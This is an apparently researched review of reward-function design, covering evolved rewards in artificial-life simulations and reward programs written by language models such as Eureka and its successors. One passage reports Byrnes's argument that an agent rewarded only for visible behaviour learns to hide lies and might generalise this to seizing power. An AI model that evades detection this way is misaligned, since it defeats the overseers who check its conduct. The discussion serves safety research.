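Where food was easy to find, agents survived whatever their reward was, so selection had little effect on the reward. The result in the last row is more surprising, because survival was about as hard there as in the baseline. Kanagawa and Doya think that learning matters more for survival when the location of food changes, and that this favours rewards that save energy.

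Further runs added a second kind of food. In one set it gave only 0.2 units of energy, and in another it was poisonous and took away 0.4 or 0.6 units (the paper gives both figures). The weight for normal food was again strongly positive. The weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive, and the weight for poison was positive in most runs. Agents could survive with a liking for poison because normal food was more common. With up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, an agent that ate whatever it met would still gain an average of (3 × 1 − 0.6)/4 = 0.6 units per item.

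A weight can become large without being favoured by selection. When Kanagawa and Doya let weights mutate without selection, the weights eventually spread to the extremes of the allowed range. Agreement between separate runs is better evidence of selection, but only the food weight was consistent across runs. A child inherits all its weights from one parent, so a liking for movement or poison can spread just because it first appeared in an agent with a good food weight. Thousands of agents in one run may share the same recent ancestors, so the five runs count as five observations.

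### Coins, vitamins and poisons

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) replaced random mutation with changes based on a parent's experience. The agents, called Ents, live in a simulated three-dimensional world where plants grow from light. Ents can eat plants or each other, pick up objects, and give things to other Ents. An Ent lives for at most about 200 seconds, and two Ents reproduce by touching when at least one is ready to be a mother.

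The reward is a weighted sum of seven quantities: food eaten, offspring, pain, and changes in the Ent's holdings of four "currencies", one of which is coins. Bailey chose the starting weights by hand, with 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring and 0.3 for coins. The weight for pain stays fixed, and the others change at each birth:

1. For each quantity, the mother's total reward so far is compared with an expected total for her age, which she inherited from her own mother.
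2. If she has earned more than expected, her child gets a slightly higher weight and a higher expectation.
3. If she has earned less, both go down.

If a mother was expected to have earned 9 from coins by her age but has earned 12, her child will like coins more. This rule favours whatever mothers did more than expected, whether or not it was useful, and survival matters only because it affects who becomes a mother.

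Bailey's main test was a trap. Coins are useless, but Ents had learned to collect them, and the supply kept rising. With a fixed policy, populations coped with up to 30 coins every ten seconds, but 50 always killed them because they spent too little time eating and reproducing. In the trap, the supply started at 10 and reached 107 halfway through the slower runs and 150 halfway through the faster ones. Bailey compared six conditions, in which "evolution" means that inherited traits such as body size and lifespan could change:

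| Condition | Survived slower rise | Survived faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Evolution only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and evolution | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and changing rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| All three | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning alone kept populations alive about 60% longer, but the Ents were still learning to collect coins. When the rewards could change, the reward weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the populations that survived. Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food to do so. In the faster runs, letting their bodies evolve as well removed the whole benefit.

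In another test, picking up a coin also gave energy and made reproduction more likely. All 12 populations survived with these "vitamins", and the coin weight rose to its maximum of 1. The food weight fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones. When coins were poisonous instead, 9 of 12 populations survived weak poison, but none of 12 survived stronger poison that also arrived faster. In a final test, Ents that had never seen coins learned to collect vitamins and ignored ordinary coins.

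These results show that a population can change its own rewards fast enough to escape a trap that agents learning from a fixed reward do not escape. They don't show that the mother's experience is needed, because no condition changed the rewards at random. The rule can also prolong a decline, because once a weight has fallen, the same number of coins earns less reward and the next mother is more likely to fall short of her expectation. But the vitamin results show that weights can also rise.

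The Ents also all share one policy, which learns from everyone's rewards. The inputs Bailey lists for it don't include an Ent's own reward weights, so an Ent with a low coin weight behaves no differently from one with a high weight until the shared policy has learned from the whole population's rewards. This process, which Bailey describes as a majority vote, doesn't test what happens when individuals with different incentives compete.

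### Rewards that spread and rewards a designer wants

In a world with birth and death, a reward spreads if agents that learn from it leave more offspring than their neighbours, even if it makes the whole population worse off. In the earlier Cleanup calculation, free riders always end up with more apples than the cleaners they play with. If apples determined the number of offspring, rewards for free riding would take over in randomly mixed groups, even though groups of cleaners do far better. Wang and colleagues' shared networks avoided this because the search scored them on the group's total, which is not calculated in a world without a written score.

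One reply is that the designer can build a world where agents benefit from cooperating. The essay *morality as cooperation part i humans* takes a similar view of AI safety. It argues that we probably can't devise a reward function that constrains an agent more intelligent than its creator, and suggests looking at the problem in terms of cooperation and ecology.

Biology offers a well-understood way to make cooperation pay, which is to let relatives interact. By Hamilton's rule, a costly act of help can spread if

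relatedness × benefit to others > cost to the helper

A player who cleans in the Cleanup example loses 10 apples and gives the other four players 20 each, or 80 in all. Cleaning can therefore spread if the players' relatedness is above 10/80, or 1/8, the relatedness of first cousins. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) build relatedness into the reward by giving each agent a set of genes and a reward that takes into account the other agents that share them. They study these agents in network games based on the prisoner's dilemma. A designer who uses such a reward can decide who has a reason to help whom by deciding who shares genes.

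Abrantes and colleagues had tried a similar reward in a world where agents gather food, reproduce and attack their neighbours. At each step, an agent's reward is the sum, over everyone alive, of the fraction of genes they have in common:

rᵢ = Σⱼ k(i, j)

An agent counts as 1 in its own sum, and another that shares half its genes counts as 0.5. When the agent dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that live on. The reward function stays fixed, so agents learn to reproduce their genes but do not evolve a reward for doing so.

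In the simpler version of this world, five families competed, and all the members of a family had the same genes. Agents first learned to attack everyone they met. As they got better at finding food, families grew and their members met more often, so attacks within families increased. The agents then learned to recognise relatives and spare them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food and allowed a larger population. Few designers would have asked for this behaviour. Cooperation was beneficial only within the family.

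Making a behaviour harmful doesn't guarantee that a population will evolve to dislike it. In Kanagawa and Doya's world, eating poison drained energy, but a liking for poison persisted, probably because the loss was too small for selection to act on reliably. In Bailey's world, a stronger penalty killed every population before its rewards had adapted. These are different systems, so the results don't define a safe range of penalties. Making cooperation beneficial may be just as unreliable a way to encourage it. Ents could give things to each other and send signals, but Bailey found no major consistent trend in either.

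Rewards that adapt to a world may also fail when that world changes. The Ents that lived on vitamins nearly lost their reward for eating. Bailey didn't then remove the vitamins to test whether the old reward could recover before the population starved.

The designer of a cooperative world also has to decide what counts as cooperation and make sure that only cooperation benefits the agents. Writing an outer score poses much the same problem, and agents could exploit a flawed rule for energy or births just as they could a flawed score.

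### Human social drives as a model

People are the best evidence that a reward function can lead to kindness. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that human brains have something like a reward function, made of innate drives such as pain and hunger. Some of these drives at least sometimes lead people to be compassionate and follow norms. Byrnes expects future AI systems to learn mainly from rewards, as brains do, and thinks the wrong reward function would make them indifferent to whether people live or die. He says nobody knows the right one, so researchers should learn how the human drives work and use them as a starting point.

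Byrnes's main objection to ordinary reward functions is that they depend only on an agent's visible actions or the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls these "behaviorist" rewards. Such a reward function can penalize a lie only if the lie is detected. Byrnes argues that a capable agent would therefore learn to avoid detection, and might eventually apply the same lesson to seizing power.

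He thinks that human social drives differ because they also respond to what is going on inside the brain. For example, someone may feel bad about a friend's suffering when the friend is far away, or feel proud from imagining that others approve. If the drives responded only to what a person could see, looking away would end the discomfort.

Byrnes proposes to find such a reward by studying the brain, but his argument is also relevant to finding one by search. Birth and death depend only on outcomes, so selection does not act against an agent that cheats without losing energy or having fewer offspring. But human drives came from natural selection, which also works on outcomes, so a search of this kind could in principle find them if the candidate rewards could depend on an agent's internal state. Kanagawa and Doya's rewards depend only on eating and movement, and Bailey's only on events such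 as eating, giving birth and picking up coins, so neither study could have found the kind of reward Byrnes has in mind, however long it ran.

Natural selection also gave people drives that make them spiteful and eager to pick fights. Byrnes thinks it may be possible to weaken these drives without losing compassion, but expects side effects. He also warns that in a world with many AI systems, competition would favour replacing generous systems with ruthless and selfish ones. A reward that a designer chose for its kindness could therefore still be replaced by one that spreads better.

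Byrnes has hypotheses about how the human drives work, but he says they need much more development, including data on how the relevant parts of the brain are connected. He has not yet offered a finished reward function, and says a suitable one may not exist.

In 2022, three volunteers announced AInteLope, a project to test some of these ideas in simulation. By August they had built a simple world with a learning agent and listed more than 60 candidate instincts. They planned to show that a few simple instincts could produce complex behaviour in one agent and perhaps speed up its training. They would then move to groups, where they hoped a few instincts would lead agents to behave as if they valued altruism or honesty. The researchers would choose the instincts, so this is reward design by hand, with a group of agents in the inner loop.

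As with the shared networks in Cleanup, the group tests would need to include some selfish learners to show whether they could exploit agents with these instincts.

When the project was announced, the group experiments were still a plan. A first status report, *aintelope project update*, describes slow but steady progress, with volunteers doing all the work until September 2023. In 2026, the Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* page lists a different project for the founder, a method for finding agents inside complex systems without assuming what those agents are.

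## 2023 to 2026: Reward programs written by language models

Most searches before 2023 adjusted the numbers in a reward function whose form people had chosen, such as the weights on 13 events in Capture the Flag. Niekum's genetic programming could also change the form, but only through random edits. A large language model, trained on text and code, can write a whole reward function from a description of the task and revise it in response to written feedback, for example by adding a term or replacing a formula. The outer loop then searches over programs, and the model's changes are much better than random guesses. Testing most candidates still requires training an agent, so the methods differ mainly in how they decide what to write next and which candidates to train on.

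### How Eureka writes and revises a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the method on which most later work builds:

1. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, receives a description of the task and the simulator code that defines what a reward can depend on, such as the position of each fingertip.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Some don't run, but for every task at least one of the first 16 did.
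3. The system trains an agent on each program and scores it by a task metric, such as running speed or whether a door is open.
4. The system takes the program with the best score and summarises its training in text, listing the task metric and the value of each part of the reward at intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives the program and the summary and writes 16 revised programs. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for five rounds in all.

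The prompt also contains advice on how to use the summary. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If one part of the reward hardly changes during training, the agent isn't learning to affect it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop that part. If one part is much larger than the rest, GPT-4 should scale it down. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task metric, without the values of the separate parts, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

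One of their examples is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation:

R = 0.5 exp(−30d) + 0.3 exp(−10f) − 0.2p

Here d measures how far the object is from the target orientation, f is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and p is a penalty for spinning. GPT-4 wrote this version by changing the 20 in an earlier formula to 30, rewriting the fingertip term, and adding the penalty.

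A person can read this program more easily than an evolved neural network, but the names in it can mislead. When the object's spin ω is above 0.5, the penalty is

p = exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

which gets smaller as the object spins faster. It costs the agent 0.12 at a spin of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5, so it barely discourages fast spinning. Eureka has no step that checks whether a term matches its name, and it keeps any program that scores well.

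### Eureka's results and their cost

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks. Nine come from Isaac Gym, a fast robot simulator, and include running, hovering and opening a cabinet. The other 20 come from Bi-DexHands, in which two robot hands throw, stack and open things. Both benchmarks include rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the other 20, or 24 of 29 in total. The test favoured the human rewards in one respect, since the benchmarks' learning settings had been chosen to work well with them. But Eureka had many attempts at each task, with five separate searches and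 up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 training runs, or up to 11,600 runs across all 29 tasks.

They also checked whether revision helped or whether GPT-4 only needed more attempts. Two rounds of 16 programs gave better results on both benchmarks than 32 programs written at once.

The best-known demonstration was a simulated hand that spins a pen. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin, with the same reward in both stages. An agent trained only on the spin couldn't complete a single turn, so the result depended on the two-stage training as well as the reward.

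### Populations, trees and pools

In each new round, Eureka has GPT-4 revise the best program from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one, as Chang, Liu and colleagues point out in *R²E* (2026). The earlier program can still be the final answer. Later methods keep more of what the search has found.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) keeps a population of reward functions, divided into 13 groups to preserve variety. GPT-4 Turbo creates each new function by either changing one part of an existing one or combining the best parts of two, with equal probability. A new function stays if it scores at least as well as its group's average, and functions occasionally move between groups.

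In REvolve, people provide the outer score. In each generation, ten volunteers each watched 20 pairs of videos, 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the agent they preferred. The Elo system turned their choices into ratings. The volunteers also ticked boxes for what they liked and what needed work, and GPT-4 Turbo received this feedback when it revised a reward.

The three tasks were driving a simulated car, running with a humanoid body and opening a door with a robot hand. Each search took seven generations of 16 rewards, or 112 training runs. One generation of the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, so a full search for that task took about two weeks. Hazra and colleagues used only two seeds because the searches needed so much computing time.

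New judges then compared the best agents from each method. REvolve's Elo rating was higher than Eureka's by 76 points in driving, 29 in running and 72 in opening the door. By the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer REvolve's agent in about 61%, 54% and 60% of comparisons. Eureka had received the same kind of human feedback in this test, so the difference comes from how the two methods search.

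*RF-Agent*, published in February 2026, arranges the rewards in a tree in which each new reward branches off from the one it revises. To choose where to branch next, the search moves down the tree and at each level picks the reward with the highest value of

Q + λ(√(2 ln(N + 1)/n) + v)

Q reflects the scores of the reward and its descendants, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N is how often the search has visited the parent, and n is how often it has visited the reward itself. If the parent has had ten visits, the square root is 1.55 for a reward with two visits and 0.77 for one with eight, so the search also tries branches it has visited less. The number v is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert, which helps early on, when nearly every candidate scores zero. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on, which shifts effort towards the best branches.

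The language model can then extend a branch in five ways. It can change the reward's structure, change only its numbers, or borrow parts from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree. It can also review the revisions that led to the reward, or write a deliberately different one. RF-Agent's outer score is the task metric, as in Eureka. Each search trained 80 candidates per task on seven Isaac Gym tasks and 512 per task on ten Bi-DexHands tasks, and the winners were tested on five seeds.

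In August 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *MLREF* (2026), changed what the search preserves. A reward in MLREF is a weighted sum of modules, each a small named program for one aspect of the task:

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

The modules stay in a pool from round to round. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite them, and the search goes back to the previous pool if all the new versions do much worse than the best so far.

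Each module's weight combines the language model's assessment with a correlation. If a module's reward rises along with the task metric during training, possibly with a delay, the module gets more weight. The correlation takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether a module helped the agent improve. A module that gives reward whenever the agent succeeds at the task will correlate with success even if it didn't help the agent learn.

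Liu and colleagues covered 17 tasks. For each task, they ran the search three times, with nine rounds per search and three rewards per round, for a total of 81 training runs. They kept the reward that scored best on the task metric and tested it on five seeds.

R²E, published in October 2026, gives the language model three roles. The Explorer writes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes careful changes to the best reward so far, and the Evolver combines two good rewards. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards from any round, and a new reward enters by beating the worst of the five. The first of the five rounds has 16 free attempts. The next four split their 16 attempts as follows:

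| Round | Explorer | Guardian | Evolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average, the Guardian's 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. The Explorer's scores varied the most, so the three prompts led the same model to write different kinds of reward. Chang and colleagues used 80 training runs for each of 14 tasks, chose rewards by their scores on the task metric, and tested the chosen rewards on five seeds.

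Their experiments with smaller budgets also suggest that revision helps. With all 16 attempts in one round, agents opened a pen in 39% of trials. With 20 attempts spread over five rounds of four, they did so in 60%. Adding two rounds to go from 80 attempts to 112 raised the success rate only from 90% to 92%.

### Screening rewards before training

These methods train an agent on every program that runs. In *EvoNav* (May 2026), Zhao, Hua and colleagues try to reject weak candidates sooner, because training is slow on their task of steering a robot through a crowd of simulated people.

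The first stage screens reward functions without training any agents. The system ranks a set of recorded journeys by simple rules that put success above partial progress and partial progress above a collision. It then ranks the same journeys by the reward each would have earned, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. For example, with three journeys, one of each kind, a reward that puts success first but the collision above partial progress has a correlation of 0.5 with the rules. Screening one generation takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

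In the second stage, small agents train briefly on the surviving rewards, and the language model revises each reward using several measures of behaviour. In the third stage, full agents train for a few last rounds of revision.

Like the reward distances discussed earlier, the first stage may reject a good guidance reward or keep one that agents can't learn from. The second stage can catch rewards that agents learn from slowly, but the rewards that the first stage rejected never reach it.

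### How much the new methods gain over Eureka

Three of the later methods compare themselves with Eureka on Isaac Gym tasks, with about 80 training runs per task for each method. They use the same formula to put the tasks on one scale:

score = (method − sparse) ÷ (human − sparse)

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the task metric, and "human" is the result of training on the benchmark's own reward. A score of 1 means the method did as well as the human reward.

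This scale gives one task far too much influence. In *RF-Agent*, a robot arm opened a cabinet in 11% of trials with the human reward and 4% with the sparse one. Because the difference is 7 percentage points, every extra 7 points of success adds 1 to the score. A reward that always works would score (1 − 0.04)/0.07 = 13.7, while scores on the other tasks rarely exceed 2. The last two columns below leave out the cabinet task and average the remaining published results.

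| Method | Language model | Tasks | Eureka | New method | Eureka, no cabinet | New method, no cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 7 | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 | 2.13 | 3.29 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| R²E | Qwen3-Max | 6 | 1.46 | 2.49 | 1.13 | 1.36 |

Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent's gain falls from 34% to 12% and R²E's from 71% to 21%, while MLREF does slightly worse than Eureka. MLREF and R²E did find rewards that open the cabinet almost every time, but that is little evidence of how well they do on the other tasks.

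Scores are comparable only between the two methods in each row. Eureka's score for running with a four-legged "ant", for example, is 5.8 in the first study, 12.4 in the second and 6.6 in the third. Liu and colleagues trained their final agents for 20,000 rounds of updates but took the human and sparse results from RF-Agent's experiments, so their scores may look high relative to the human rewards. The table omits the Bi-DexHands results because the studies used different sets of tasks and, in RF-Agent's case, a much larger budget. It also omits REvolve and EvoNav, which used other tasks.

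The results for two-handed tasks are also inconsistent. With GPT-4o mini, a small language model, RF-Agent matched or slightly beat the human-written reward at placing an object in a bucket, while Eureka reached less than half the human level. When Liu and colleagues repeated the task with a newer language model, Eureka succeeded in 71% of trials and RF-Agent in 18%. Of their 17 tasks, Eureka had the best average on eight, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three, but MLREF had the highest average success on the two-handed tasks, at 71% against Eureka's 66%.

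The choice of language model often mattered more than the choice of search. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o on three tasks, MLREF kept only 41% of its performance on average. When they removed the module pool instead, it kept 73%. In *RF-Agent*, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o raised Eureka's score from 0.83 to 1.19 but RF-Agent's only from 1.25 to 1.34, again leaving out the cabinet. A better search can apparently make up for a weaker model, and it may help less when the model is good.

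### What the search scores

Eureka, RF-Agent, MLREF and R²E all select rewards by the task result of a single learner. Detailed feedback about each part of a reward guides what the language model writes next and, in MLREF, also helps to choose and weight the modules, but it doesn't count towards the reward's score. Because the score depends only on the task metric, two rewards that lead to the same success rate tie, even if one agent moves safely and the other nearly breaks the robot.

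At least one of the benchmark's door-task metrics seems to be wrong as printed. In the task list by Ma and colleagues, the description that GPT-4 received for DoorCloseOutward is about opening a closed door, but the metric counts a success when the door-handle distance is below 0.5. Two other tasks are named for opening doors, but one counts distances above 0.5 as successes and the other counts distances below it. A search would still find rewards that score well on a wrong metric. RF-Agent and MLREF later reused DoorCloseOutward.

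Even a correct metric can leave out what people want. Ma and colleagues had a person guide GPT-4 with written comments while a simulated humanoid learned to run. They then showed 20 people videos of this humanoid and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, which had a safer and more stable gait. It ran a bit slower, so a search that scored only speed would have chosen the other one.

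REvolve uses judges' preferences as the score, so nobody has to write a formula for good driving. But the judges see only half a minute of behaviour, which may not include a rare crash.

A later test in REvolve also shows how much results depend on the measure. Hazra and colleagues trained new agents on the winning driving reward in busier traffic and scored them with a hand-written formula. REvolve's car scored 0.68, close to a human driver's 0.75 and above Eureka's 0.57. But its drives ended after 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000.

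EvoNav's results show a different conflict, between reaching the goal and staying out of people's way. In the harder of two crowd settings, Zhao and colleagues report that the EvoNav robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, against 86.7% for Eureka and 89.4% for CrowdNav++, an earlier method with a hand-designed reward. It also had the fewest collisions. However, it scored 7.7 for intruding on people's paths, where lower is better, against 7.3 for Eureka and 4.2 for CrowdNav++, and it kept slightly less distance from people than either.

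A score based only on success would have missed the discomfort to pedestrians. EvoNav measures this discomfort, but the language model decides how to weigh the metrics when it ranks the candidates. Nobody specifies how much discomfort is acceptable for a successful trip, so it is hard to say whether the final reward strikes the right balance.

### Prior exposure to the tasks

A language model might write a good reward because it has seen one for the same task. Ma and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for Eureka, since both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. They also found that most of Eureka's rewards on the Isaac Gym tasks were weakly correlated with the human ones. A few were negatively correlated with the human rewards but worked much better than them, so GPT-4 was evidently not copying the benchmark's rewards.

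This doesn't rule out help from similar tasks. Researchers had been training simulated humanoids to run for about a decade, and GPT-4's training data probably included reward functions for that task. Such knowledge helps an engineer who wants a working robot, but it has to be taken into account when predicting how well the method will do on a task that nobody has written about.

Hazra and colleagues gave the variables in their environments unusual names and didn't tell GPT-4 Turbo which simulator they were using, to make it harder for the model to recall a particular program. However, a model could still recognise a car from a list of speeds and distances.

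The argument from dates no longer works for the 2026 studies, because GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Max all appeared after the benchmarks and after the first Eureka paper, whose team had promised to publish every reward it generated. Good results on those tasks may therefore partly reflect recall. Comparisons within one study are safer because both methods use the same language model, but one prompt may still draw out remembered code better than another.

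### New seeds, longer training and other learners

Eureka, RF-Agent, MLREF and R²E all train new agents on the winning reward with five seeds. This guards against a reward that won the search through one lucky run. But the spread across those five agents measures only how much training varies under one reward. A second search might find a much better or worse reward, and the reported error ranges don't include that variation.

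Liu and colleagues also tested the winning rewards with longer training, using 20,000 rounds of updates instead of the 3,000 used during the search. On three tasks, the rewards that the full version of MLREF had ranked highest were still the best after longer training. Versions with parts of the method removed often chose rewards that scored well in the search but did poorly in the final test. Three tasks are too few to show that the full method is generally better, but the results do show that a reward program chosen after short training can be the wrong one.

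There is less evidence about other learning algorithms. The main experiments in Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF use one algorithm, PPO, both to select the rewards and to test them. Ma and colleagues recognise that a reward's success depends on the learner, and give this as one reason for Eureka's text summaries. The summaries describe how one learner responded to each part of the reward, so revisions based on them should fit that learner better.

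REvolve used two other algorithms, one for driving and another for the two robot tasks, and found rewards that worked with each. This suggests that language models can write rewards for several kinds of learner, but each winner was tested only with the algorithm that had selected it, so the results don't show that one finished reward works with all of them. In Booth and colleagues' experiments on Hungry-Thirsty, rankings of rewards changed almost completely between algorithms. Testing Eureka's 29 winning programs for the same problem, using a second algorithm and five seeds each, would take 145 training runs, a little over 1% of the number allowed for the searches that found them.

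## 2024 to 2026: Language models that write rewards for teams

A reward program that works well with one learner can fail with two. Any reward program has to make the right behaviour worthwhile, but a program for several learners also divides the credit for their joint result, and each learner's best behaviour depends on how the others are rewarded.

Suppose a soup needs three onions and a plate. Each delivery earns every cook 20, and a language model writes a program that adds a reward of 1 for each onion a cook puts in the pot. This works with a single cook, who has to fetch a plate and serve the soup to earn anything more once the pot is full. With two cooks, if one adds all the onions and the other fetches the plate, the first earns 23 per soup and the second earns 20. Each cook therefore gains by waiting for the other to fetch the plate, and if both wait, the soup is never served. If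 the program also gave 3 for fetching the plate, both jobs would earn 23 and neither cook would have a reason to wait.

### Reward programs for two cooks

In March 2026, Dogan Urgun and Gokhan Gungor applied Eureka's cycle of writing, testing and revising to Overcooked-AI, a game of this kind, in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. Two agents fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. They share a reward of 20 points for each delivery and get nothing for fetching or cooking. An episode lasts 200 steps.

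The reward program receives facts about the latest step and returns a separate number for each agent. Agent i then learns from

r̃ᵢ = r_team + λrᵢ

where r_team is the shared delivery reward, rᵢ is the program's extra reward for agent i, and λ is a fixed weight.

Every program has to pass some checks before training. It must accept the right inputs, return outputs in the right format, give the same output for the same input, keep its rewards within set limits, and handle missing facts. If it crashes, the language model receives the error and has a limited number of attempts to fix it. These checks can't detect bad incentives. A program that rewards an agent for picking up an onion, with no penalty for putting it down again, could pass them all. If the limit were 1 per step and λ were 1, an agent could in principle collect 200 points in an episode without cooking anything, the same as for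 ten deliveries.

The agents then train from scratch with MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation). Each agent has its own policy network, which receives only that agent's observations. Another network, the critic, is used only during training. It receives information about the whole kitchen and estimates how much reward will follow. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. The algorithm limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. With the 20% limit used here, if an action starts with a probability of 0.30, the algorithm stops raising it at 0.36 until the agents gather new experience.

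For each kitchen layout, the search ran two generations of four candidates and trained agents on each candidate for 21 iterations. The outer score was the return from deliveries alone, so a program that taught the agents to move onions around without delivering anything would have scored badly. The language model received the first generation's results and three diagnostics before it wrote the second.

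### Three diagnostics for a team's rewards

The diagnostics describe how the extra rewards are spread and how the agents behave. Let Sᵢ be the discounted total of agent i's extra rewards in an episode with n agents. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the first formula is

payoff imbalance = Σ |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| ÷ [(n − 1) Σ |Sᵢ|]

where the upper sum covers every pair of agents. For two agents with totals of 9 and 1, the imbalance is 8/10 = 0.8. It is 0 if the totals are equal and 1 if one agent gets everything. It measures reward and not work, so two equally busy cooks can have an imbalance of 0.8 if the program values one job nine times as much as the other.

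incentive alignment = average over pairs of corr(rᵢ, rⱼ)

This is the correlation between two agents' extra rewards across the steps of an episode. Urgun and Gungor interpret values near 1 as a sign that the rewards reinforce each other, and values near or below 0 as a possible sign of conflict. But complementary jobs often earn their rewards at different moments. Suppose one cook passes onions over a counter, and the other puts each one in the pot a step later:

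| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for passing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for filling the pot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correlation is −1, the lowest possible value, although each cook's work helps the other. If the program instead rewarded both cooks whenever they stood side by side, the correlation would be 1, and neither would have any extra reason to cook.

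action coupling = average over pairs of I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ) ÷ √(H(Aᵢ)H(Aⱼ))

This is called normalised mutual information. The entropy H measures how unpredictable an agent's actions are, and the mutual information I measures how much one agent's action helps predict the other's. Suppose two agents each use two actions equally often. Their coupling is 0 if they choose independently, 0.19 if their actions match 75% of the time, and 1 if they always match. High coupling is not always useful, since two cooks who keep blocking each other in a corridor by stepping to the same side also have a coupling of 1.

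### Results in four kitchens

The table gives the average return per episode for agents trained on the delivery reward alone and for the best program in each generation.

| Layout | Delivery reward only | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room (a small shared space) | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination (agents must hand items over) | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring (a circular corridor) | 13 | 102 | 153 |
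| Asymmetric Advantages (each agent is closer to different things) | 231 | 322 | 381 |

Returns grew by the largest factors in Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring, where agents trained only on the delivery reward seldom completed a soup.

The Coordination Ring baseline seems to contain a misprint. The paper gives a return of 13 but only 0.15 deliveries, which would be worth 3 points, since everywhere else in the published results the return is exactly 20 times the average number of deliveries. Urgun and Gungor call the rise to 7.65 deliveries nearly twelvefold, but from 0.15 it would be 51-fold. A baseline of 0.65 deliveries would fit both the return and the twelvefold gain. The printed standard deviation of 5 points is also too small, since returns in multiples of 20 that average 13 must have a standard deviation of at least 9.5.

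The standard deviations measure how much one trained pair's results vary between evaluation episodes, not how much they would change if the agents trained again with another seed. Urgun and Gungor report no repeated training runs. Each generation's result is also the best of four, so luck could easily explain the rise from 180 to 188 in Cramped Room, but is less likely to explain the rise from 13 to 153 in Coordination Ring.

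The baseline agents received no reward for intermediate steps. A comparison with agents given a simple hand-written reward for putting onions in the pot would have been a harder test, and would have shown whether the language model improved on an engineer's first guess.

### Whether the diagnostics helped

Action coupling rose with each generation in all four layouts. Incentive alignment rose in every layout except Forced Coordination, where the return still tripled. That layout depends most on handovers, so its agents may well have earned their rewards at different moments. Payoff imbalance fell in that layout, which suggests the later programs gave agents in both roles rewards they could learn from.

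These trends don't show that the diagnostics improved the search. Agents that deliver more soup usually coordinate more, so any successful reward might raise their coupling. The averages also include only candidates above a minimum return. The search ran for only two generations, so the diagnostics could influence only the second. Measuring their effect would require another search with the team return as the only feedback, which Urgun and Gungor don't report.

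Results for single agents are a reason not to take the benefit for granted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) found that only four of the 30 design choices it tested in this kind of search clearly helped. One of the four was summarising the feedback, so the form of the feedback can matter. For groups, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) studies how feedback on several social measures affects a language model's work in social dilemmas, but the model writes the agents' policies, not their rewards.

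### The same method with three learning algorithms

Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, had a language model write rewards for small teams that learned with different algorithms. Each agent's reward mixes an individual part and a team part:

Rᵢ = αᵢR_local + (1 − αᵢ)R_team

The language model also wrote functions that add information to what the agents observe, such as their distance from each landmark. The search ran for four rounds with three rewards in each. The two tasks were Spread, in which three agents had to cover three landmarks, and Reference, in which two agents each had to guide the other to a landmark.

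Besides MAPPO, they used VDN and QMIX, which already divide credit among agents. VDN trains one value estimate per agent so that the estimates add up to the team's value, and QMIX learns a more flexible way to combine them. The table gives the percentage of landmarks covered.

| Task and algorithm | Original | New rewards | New observations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, MAPPO | 24.0 | 32.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
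| Spread, VDN | 38.0 | 36.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
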